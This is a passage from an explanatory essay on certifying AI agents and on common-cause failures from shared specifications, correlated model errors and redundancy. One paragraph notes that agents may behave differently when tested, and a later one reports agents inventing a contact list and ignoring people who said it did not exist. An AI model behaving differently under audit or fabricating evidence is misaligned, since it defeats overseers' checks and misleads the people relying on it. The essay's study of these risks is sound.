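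Certification schemes for agents could copy parts of this system. The supplier still chooses its auditor under AIUC-1. A group of buyers or insurers could instead collect the fees, assign the auditors and pay for repeat tests. If a full assessment takes 120 hours, repeating a fifth of it adds 24 hours, which seems reasonable for an agent that handles money. Penalties may be harder to arrange, because a small shop can't easily punish a large supplier, but a contract that suspends payment after a failed retest would help.

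### Where agents differ

A repeat test is harder to interpret for an agent than for a chimney. In Gujarat, engineers typically repeated the readings ten days after the auditor's visit, and an honest auditor's readings should have been close to theirs on average. An agent may respond differently to the same request a minute later. Suppose it breaks a rule in 5 per cent of runs, and the auditor and the checker each run the test 20 times. Each has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no violation, so in 46 per cent of cases only one of them sees a violation, even though both are honest. They would need many more runs before they could treat a difference as evidence of a false report.

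Agents also change faster. A year-long certificate may suit an office firewall, but a supplier can replace an agent's model several times a year, and each replacement makes much of the test evidence out of date.

Attackers can read a published standard for agents and look for what it leaves out, whereas nobody designs infections to get past a surgical checklist. Cyber Essentials, the closest of the four cases, doesn't cover advanced, targeted attacks. Even a control that stops nearly every known attack this year may stop fewer next year.

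The agent itself may also behave differently during a test, as Kumar and Jha noted of some models. Plants in Gujarat could do this too, because they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. Testers could mix unannounced test cases into an agent's ordinary requests and send any payments from those cases to a test account.

Agents are much easier to study in randomised trials than hospitals or factories. The refund shop could send half of its requests, chosen at random, through a new control and handle the rest as before. If the control cut wrong refunds from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the shop would need about 4,700 refunds in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At 2,000 refunds a day, that would take about five days. Staff would have to check refunds from both groups without knowing which had passed through the control.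 The shop would also have to repeat the trial after a major change of model.

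## Can a shared specification cause many agents to fail together?

A trial in one shop can show whether a control reduces wrong refunds there, but not whether the control could fail in a thousand shops on the same day. A *common-cause failure* occurs when one shared fault makes several systems fail. Shared specifications create more opportunities for this because they lead companies to use the same formats, software and rules. Hou, Zhao and colleagues report in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) that even competitors such as Anthropic, OpenAI and the Chinese company Baidu have adopted the same specification, MCP.

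| Where the shared fault lies | Example | Would a different supplier help? |
|---|---|---|
| The specification | MCP's error results have no standard field for whether a repeat is safe, so a harness that retries automatically could pay a refund twice | Rarely, because every product that follows the specification has the same gap |
| A widely used implementation | A popular framework drops `refundable: false` | Yes, if the other supplier's framework keeps the value |
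| A model or policy that many firms use | Hundreds of shops load the same £50 rule, which allows two refunds of £45 on one order | Only if the other model or policy has different weaknesses |

### One hundred firms

Suppose 100 firms each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious agent failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, an average of one firm fails per year, and ten or more fail in the same year about once every 13 million years.

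Now suppose half of each firm's risk comes from one component that they all use. The component has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing in a year, and if it fails, so do all 100 firms. Each firm also has a 0.5 per cent risk of its own.

| In one year | Independent failures | Half of the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of firms that fail | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chance that no firm fails | 37% | 60% |
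| Chance that one to nine firms fail | 63% | 39% |
| Chance that ten or more firms fail | About 1 in 13 million | About 1 in 200 |

A single firm has almost the same risk in both cases, so it has little reason to avoid the shared component. An insurer that covers all 100 firms has a much stronger reason. If it keeps enough money to pay nine claims, independent failures will almost never bankrupt it, but a failure of the shared component could do so in any year.

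The insurer would probably not detect the risk of a shared failure from past records. The component has a 95 per cent chance of working throughout a ten-year period. If it does, the firms sharing it would have about half as many failures as independent firms over that period, so sharing would look safer.

### Programs that different people wrote

One way to avoid a shared fault is to have several teams write the same program separately, then run all the versions and accept the majority answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

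Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each program had passed 200 test cases, the researchers ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with those of a 28th, well-tested program.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and another 17 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of cases. But several failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance, and on some inputs eight failed together.

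Voting still reduced the average failure rate by about 94 per cent. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives a rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for a group of three. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015. The actual rate was more than 20 times that.

Critics argued that better development methods would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA-led team, using methods close to the ones the critics favoured, also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. That team tested 20 programs from four universities, and voting among three programs cut the failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

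Programmers may make similar mistakes because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. The students named much the same parts as difficult. Unrelated mistakes could also make two programs fail on the same awkward input.

The experiment couldn't measure errors in the specification. The researchers had corrected ambiguities found during an earlier project, and any remaining error could have made all 28 programs wrong, including the one whose output was treated as correct. Testing also becomes impractical for very rare failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the level of reliability life-critical software needs.

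### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Companies could buy models from different suppliers to avoid shared faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this might help by comparing models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions.

| | First set of results | Second set of results |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
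| Same wrong answer when both models were wrong | 60% | 42% |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Accurate models may agree more because they mostly fail on questions with a tempting wrong answer. Some official answers may also be wrong, in which case two accurate models would agree because both are right.

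The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often a second model would catch the first one's mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer to showing this by taking all comparisons in which at least one model is wrong and calculating the share in which both give the same wrong answer. The paper also compares this share with how likely other models are to give each wrong answer.

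*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested majority voting among 15 models. The vote was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. If 15 models were each right 80 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right on more than 99 per cent of questions. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so the models did differ, but voting often didn't select the right answer.

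### Two agents that run on one model

Agents also take actions and pass work to each other, which multiple-choice tests don't cover. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested pairs of agents on retail and financial tasks, such as applying refund rules. The first agent handed its work to the second, and ordinary code checked whether each had followed its rules. The researchers used the same small Mistral model for the first agent throughout, varied the second agent's model, and ran 6,000 tasks with each pair.

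| Second agent's model | Tasks that at least one agent failed | Share of these that both failed |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 2,418 | 90% |
| A smaller model from the same company | 3,112 | 74% |
| A model from another company | 2,501 | 79% |

When two agents used the same model, one failed 39 per cent of tasks and the other failed 37 per cent. If their failures were independent, both would fail the same task about 15 per cent of the time, but they both failed on 36 per cent of tasks.

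Using a different model reduced the overlap, but choosing one from another company made no consistent difference. The smaller Mistral model failed more often on its own, which lowers its figure in the last column. The two alternatives did not differ significantly on a measure that accounts for unequal failure rates.

Some of the overlap may come from the handoff, because the second agent can fail when it receives bad work. But in separate tests where the agents never saw each other's output, two copies of one model still shared more failures than two different models did.

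Both agents failed often, so the results may not apply to better ones. In a smaller test, the first agent used the more capable Grok 4.5 and failed only 1.7 per cent of 1,901 tasks, or roughly 33. The published rates imply that the second agent also failed nearly all of those. This test also used a handoff, so it can't show whether the two models had the same weakness.

### How reliable is a group of agents?

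Multiplying agents' success rates correctly estimates how often they all succeed only if they fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate limits on reliability without assuming independence. They distinguish a *series*, in which every agent must succeed, from a *redundant* design, in which one success is enough. The *floor* is the lowest reliability consistent with the evidence.

If `m` agents have success rates `p_1` to `p_m`, the chance that all of them succeed must lie within these limits:

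```text
max(0, p_1 + … + p_m − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p_1, …, p_m)
```

Suppose three agents each succeed on 90 of 100 cases. All three succeed on 70 cases if their failures never overlap, and on 90 if they all fail on the same ten. With lower success rates, the minimum can be too low to be useful. Four agents that each succeed on 75 of 100 cases might have no case on which all four succeed.

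Counting how often pairs of agents succeed together narrows the range for how often all three do. Suppose every pair succeeds together on 87 cases. Among the 90 cases where agent A succeeds, B fails on three and C fails on three. That rules out at most six cases, so all three agents succeed on at least 84. They can't all succeed on more than 87, because no pair does.

| | Assuming independence | From individual success rates | From pair counts as well |
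|---|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 73% | 70–90% | 84–87% |
| All three fail | 0.1% | 0–10% | 4–7% |

In this example, multiplying the rates makes a series of agents look less reliable than it is. It also makes a redundant design look far safer than it is, because all three agents fail together at least 40 times as often as independent agents would.

Counts come from a limited sample, so Bhardwaj and colleagues widen each count into a range that allows for sampling error, then compute the lowest reliability consistent with all the ranges. For four agents on 717 tasks, counts for single agents and pairs gave a lower bound of 25 per cent. Adding counts for groups of three raised it to 41 per cent. This was still cautious, since all four agents had succeeded on 53 per cent of the tasks.

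The method is more useful when a company has tested its agents only in smaller groups, because a company that has run the whole group together can count the group's successes directly. Either way, the result applies to those models and that mix of tasks, and it assumes that the tasks are independent samples. A few weeks of testing would very probably miss a shared failure that happens once in 200 years.

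### When a better algorithm gives worse results

Sharing can also do harm when nothing breaks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available on its list. A firm can use its own reviewer's ranking or one from a more accurate algorithm available to both.

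Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a ranking algorithm can be accurate enough that each of two hiring firms gains by using it, whatever the other does, even though the two together would hire better people if neither used it. Their proof covers a broad class of ranking errors.

In a simplified example, three applicants are worth 100, 20 and 0 to either firm. A reviewer ranks them correctly 80 per cent of the time and in reverse order otherwise. The algorithm ranks them correctly 86 per cent of the time and also reverses the order otherwise.

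| | Firm that chooses first | Firm that chooses second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm uses its own reviewer | 80 | 29.6 | 109.6 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 86 | 20 | 106 |

With separate reviewers, the first firm sometimes hires the worst applicant and the second firm's reviewer spots the best one. The second firm always gets the middle applicant when both use the algorithm's shared list. But neither firm wants to go back to its own reviewer while the other keeps using the algorithm, because its average result would drop from 53 to 52.8.

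The size of the harm is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that overall welfare doesn't seem to be at grave risk.

Some applicants may lose more than the average suggests. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to select a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms had picked applicants at random. Good recruiters would also reject many of the same people, so not all of this is error.

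This kind of harm arises only when agents compete for something scarce. It could affect agents that buy limited stock from the same suppliers, but not agents that handle refunds for different shops, which have nothing to compete for.

### The case for sharing

Shared software can be safer because more people use it, test it and report its faults. If this attention cut the shared component's yearly risk from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent, the expected number of failures among the 100 firms would fall from 1.0 to 0.55 a year. All 100 would still fail together about once in 2,000 years, far more often than independent firms would, but the average firm would be better off. This depends on people examining the code, which wide use alone doesn't ensure.

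One repair to shared code can also protect every user. If finding and fixing a fault takes 20 hours and installing the repair takes one, 100 firms with the same fault in their own private code need 2,100 hours in total, compared with 120 if they share the code. But a faulty update can spread as widely as a repair. Sending each update to a few firms first would limit that risk, although the other firms would wait longer for urgent repairs.

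A fault that involves several products can be slow to repair, as with the data loss Patodiya found in MCP frameworks. If MCP's maintainers adopt the change proposed for December, each framework's developers will still have to implement it, and companies will have to upgrade. Nobody has counted how many agents the fault affects.

Companies that use the same software can also learn from each other's incidents. The two research groups that classified faults in MCP projects relied on developers' public reports. A company that reads such a report can check for the same fault before it loses money, whereas faults in another company's private code are usually not disclosed.

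### When does diversity help?

A second version helps most when it fails on different cases and a disagreement leads to a safe result. Knight and Leveson describe two early examples. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish railways turned signals red when two control programs disagreed. Neither system needed to determine which program was right. A shop could similarly hold a refund for an employee to review whenever two agents disagree about it.

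Bhardwaj and colleagues tested two agents on the same tasks. When both used the same model, 10 per cent of the tasks with a failure had only one agent fail, and both failed in the rest. The share with only one failure rose to 21 per cent when one agent used a model from another company. A disagreement check can catch a failure only when one agent fails and the other doesn't, so using a different company's model might double what the check catches while still missing most failures.

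Agents that use different models can also pass a mistake to one another. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which four agents, using models from more than one company, worked together to organise an event. One invented a list of 93 contacts. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

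Splitting users between two products can also make large failures more likely. Suppose the 100 firms divide equally between two components, each with a 0.5 per cent yearly risk, and the two fail independently. The chance that all 100 firms fail together falls from one in 200 to one in 40,000. But the chance that at least 50 firms fail doubles to about 1 per cent, because either component could fail. If each component also gets less testing and its risk rises to 1 per cent, the expected number of failures rises from 1.0 to 1.5 a year, and the chance that at least 50 firms fail rises to 2 per cent.

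Language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write, and people have started experimenting with them again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Testing them still takes work, and versions from one model may contain the same mistakes. A small shop's own MCP library will probably have more faults than a well-tested one, and fewer people to find them.

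The shop would probably gain more from checks that work differently from the agent. A payment service that adds up earlier refunds on an order doesn't depend on a language model, so it can stop a duplicate refund even if every model gets the case wrong. But if thousands of other shops use the same payment service, a fault in that check could affect them all at once.
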